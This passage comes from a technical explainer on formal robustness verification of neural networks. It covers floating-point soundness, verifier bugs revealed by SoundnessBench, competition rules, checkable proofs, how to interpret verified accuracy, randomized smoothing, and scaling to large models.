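The interval may still miss the value the deployed network computes. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. A verifier that follows this order gets exactly 512 without rounding, so its interval contains only that number. A processor that adds the ones after 2⁵³ but before −2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0. Interval bounds are guaranteed to cover the deployed value if the verifier follows the same fixed order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network.

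Outward rounding makes the bounds slightly looser, but its larger drawback is that it restricts how the network can be run. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. Outward rounding may also limit the verifier's speed. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they rely on GPUs to handle large networks.

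Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because a solver's error can be much larger than that allowance. It is safer to restrict activations to multiples of one step size and weights to multiples of another, so that every exact product is a multiple of the two steps' product. If the implementation's total error is always less than half the steps' product, rounding the output to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, and the verifier and the network agree.

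### Bugs that hidden counterexamples reveal

Programming mistakes can also affect inputs with large margins. Competitions usually catch a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, so they may miss one if every attack fails. In 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and these turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks to have known counterexamples that attacks could not easily find. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make it classify the rest of the set correctly. They kept only the counterexamples that neither PGD, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, nor AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, found.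 This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks.

A verifier that certifies any of these inputs is wrong. On one network with average pooling, which replaces small windows of values with their averages, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT falsely certified all nine inputs when they split on neurons. Their agreement was not independent evidence, because both tools computed their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. The library treated each window as starting where the last one ends, a bug its developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified 29 inputs on other networks, possibly because of how it used an external solver.

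Ladner and colleagues list the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples for each tool in the main track of the 2026 competition. The new tool Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN 1. These are not counts of false certificates. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples, which contributed to Agate's poor performance.

A low count doesn't prove that a tool is sound either. SobolBox had only two such results, and the competition credited it with 204 proofs. But SobolBox estimates output ranges by sampling and searching, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound".

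The 2026 competition also tightened its rule for counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Now the input must lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers compute the outputs with one fixed version of a standard program. If the outputs miss the conditions for a counterexample by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that proved the property.

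### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that developers then need to verify only the checker, instead of a large program optimised for speed.

For a proof by branch and bound, the checker goes through the tree of cases and confirms that none of them can contain a counterexample. In the example network, when both hidden neurons are on, a counterexample would need

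$$2.5 - 2x_1 \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad x_1 \le 1$$

Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The proof only has to record the multipliers, 1 and 2, and the checker does the addition. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that the checker doesn't need to divide, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false certificate, the check fails.

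The first checker for Marabou's proofs was a C++ program, which could contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in a language that also supports mathematical proofs, so its developers could prove properties of the checker. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check certificates from outside solvers. It runs and verifies the same description of the network, which removes the risk of errors in exporting the network to a verifier.

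Proofs can be very large, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce them. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cut proof size by 37% to 82% on average, and checking time by 30% to 88%. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually. But even a checked proof covers only the arithmetic it describes, so it may not apply to the deployed network.

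### How to judge a verified accuracy

A reader can check a reported figure in six steps:

1. Find out how many test inputs it covers and who chose them. If a verifier certifies 40% of 200 random images, the sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, compared with one point for 10,000 images. Benchmark problems are often not random. The competition's CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that CROWN certifies easily, so the share proved there is not a verified accuracy.
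2. Check whether misclassified inputs count as failures. In the previous section, the retuned MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 certified 64.5% of all test images and the interval-trained one 56.0%. As a share of the images each network classifies correctly, the figures are 80.7% and 80.9%, which reverses the order.
3. Check whether the radius applies before or after normalisation. Many networks first subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 after normalisation is only 2/255 in the original image.
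4. Look for the time limit and the hardware. A longer limit added seven percentage points on Liao and colleagues' small MNIST network, and a faster machine can have a similar effect.
5. Look at the attack that supplies the upper limit, since a weak one sets that limit too high. The attack should also cover certified inputs, because a single success there exposes a false certificate.
6. Find out whether the network was trained for the verifier, since the same bound can be far looser on another network.

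How timeouts are treated can completely change a comparison. The table shows how dividing the same numbers of certified images by different totals changes the results for the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in Ladner and colleagues' report.

| Certified images as a share of | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 images | 66.0% | 60.3% | 5.8 points |
| Correctly classified images | 79.1% | 70.6% | 8.4 points |
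| All images except timeouts | 70.7% | 70.4% | 0.3 points |
| Correctly classified images except timeouts | 85.8% | 84.9% | 1.0 point |

Leaving out timeouts nearly removes the difference, because the wider network had more than twice as many. The first row is the standard verified accuracy, which counts timeouts as failures. Otherwise, a verifier could raise its score by timing out on every difficult image.

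### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also produces certified accuracies, but for a different classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary network on each noisy copy, and predicts the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most common answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed prediction can't change within an l2 radius of

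$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

The exact probability p is impractical to compute for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from a sample of noisy copies, usually many thousands. The estimate has a stated chance of being too high, often 0.1% per input. Over 10,000 test inputs, this could allow up to ten false certificates on average.

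The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the underlying network has no guarantee when it is deployed without the noise. Using the smoothed classifier requires running the network many times for each prediction.

In return, smoothing works with any network that is fast enough to run many times. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, while the largest LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Smoothing results belong in a separate column, with the noise level, sample size and error probability, because listing both in one column would suggest that smoothing merely computes tighter bounds. Smoothing certificates, like the l2 certificates of 1-Lipschitz networks, cover only very small l-infinity radii.

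### What a correct certificate leaves out

Researchers can sometimes certify changes that a norm ball leaves out, such as rotations, by describing them with a few numbers. One competition benchmark connects an MNIST classifier to a second network that generates sheared digits, and the verifier bounds the classifier's output over a range of the generator's inputs. The certificate covers only images this generator can produce.

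The sets can also be very small. Another benchmark covers camera movements, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A third benchmark turns each sentence and a set of computer-generated rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains them all. Other rewordings may fall outside the box.

Verified accuracy is measured on a set of test inputs, and a new input needs its own certificate. The correct class of a new input is usually unknown. A verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same under small changes to the input, but the prediction may still be wrong.

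### The largest certified networks

The largest network with a deterministic certificate seems to be the LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters, which has a known Lipschitz constant by design.

Bound propagation needs a lot of memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) computed CROWN bounds for a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights. This took 26.8 GB of memory on one GPU, or 13.5 GB on each of two. The experiment measured memory use, so it doesn't show that the bounds are tight enough to certify anything useful.

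One way of sharing the work between GPUs gives looser bounds on deeper networks. On a six-layer network, the bounds changed by up to 792. Sharing only the storage of the weights left the bounds exactly the same and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. This second method completed a branch-and-bound proof for a CIFAR-100 network of at most 3.8 million parameters. During branch-and-bound splitting, the slopes that α-CROWN optimises for each neuron took up most of the memory, not the weights.

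The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its problems are easier than one might expect from its size, because the perturbations range from a single pixel to the whole image.

Transformers in the competition's image benchmark are far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation radius is 1/255.

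*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to models as large as GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Certifying GPT-2's next word or word fragment means comparing one logit with 50,256 others. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These results are not strict proofs, because the method multiplies part of its bound by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but the researchers raised it to 2 to eliminate false certificates they had found in testing.
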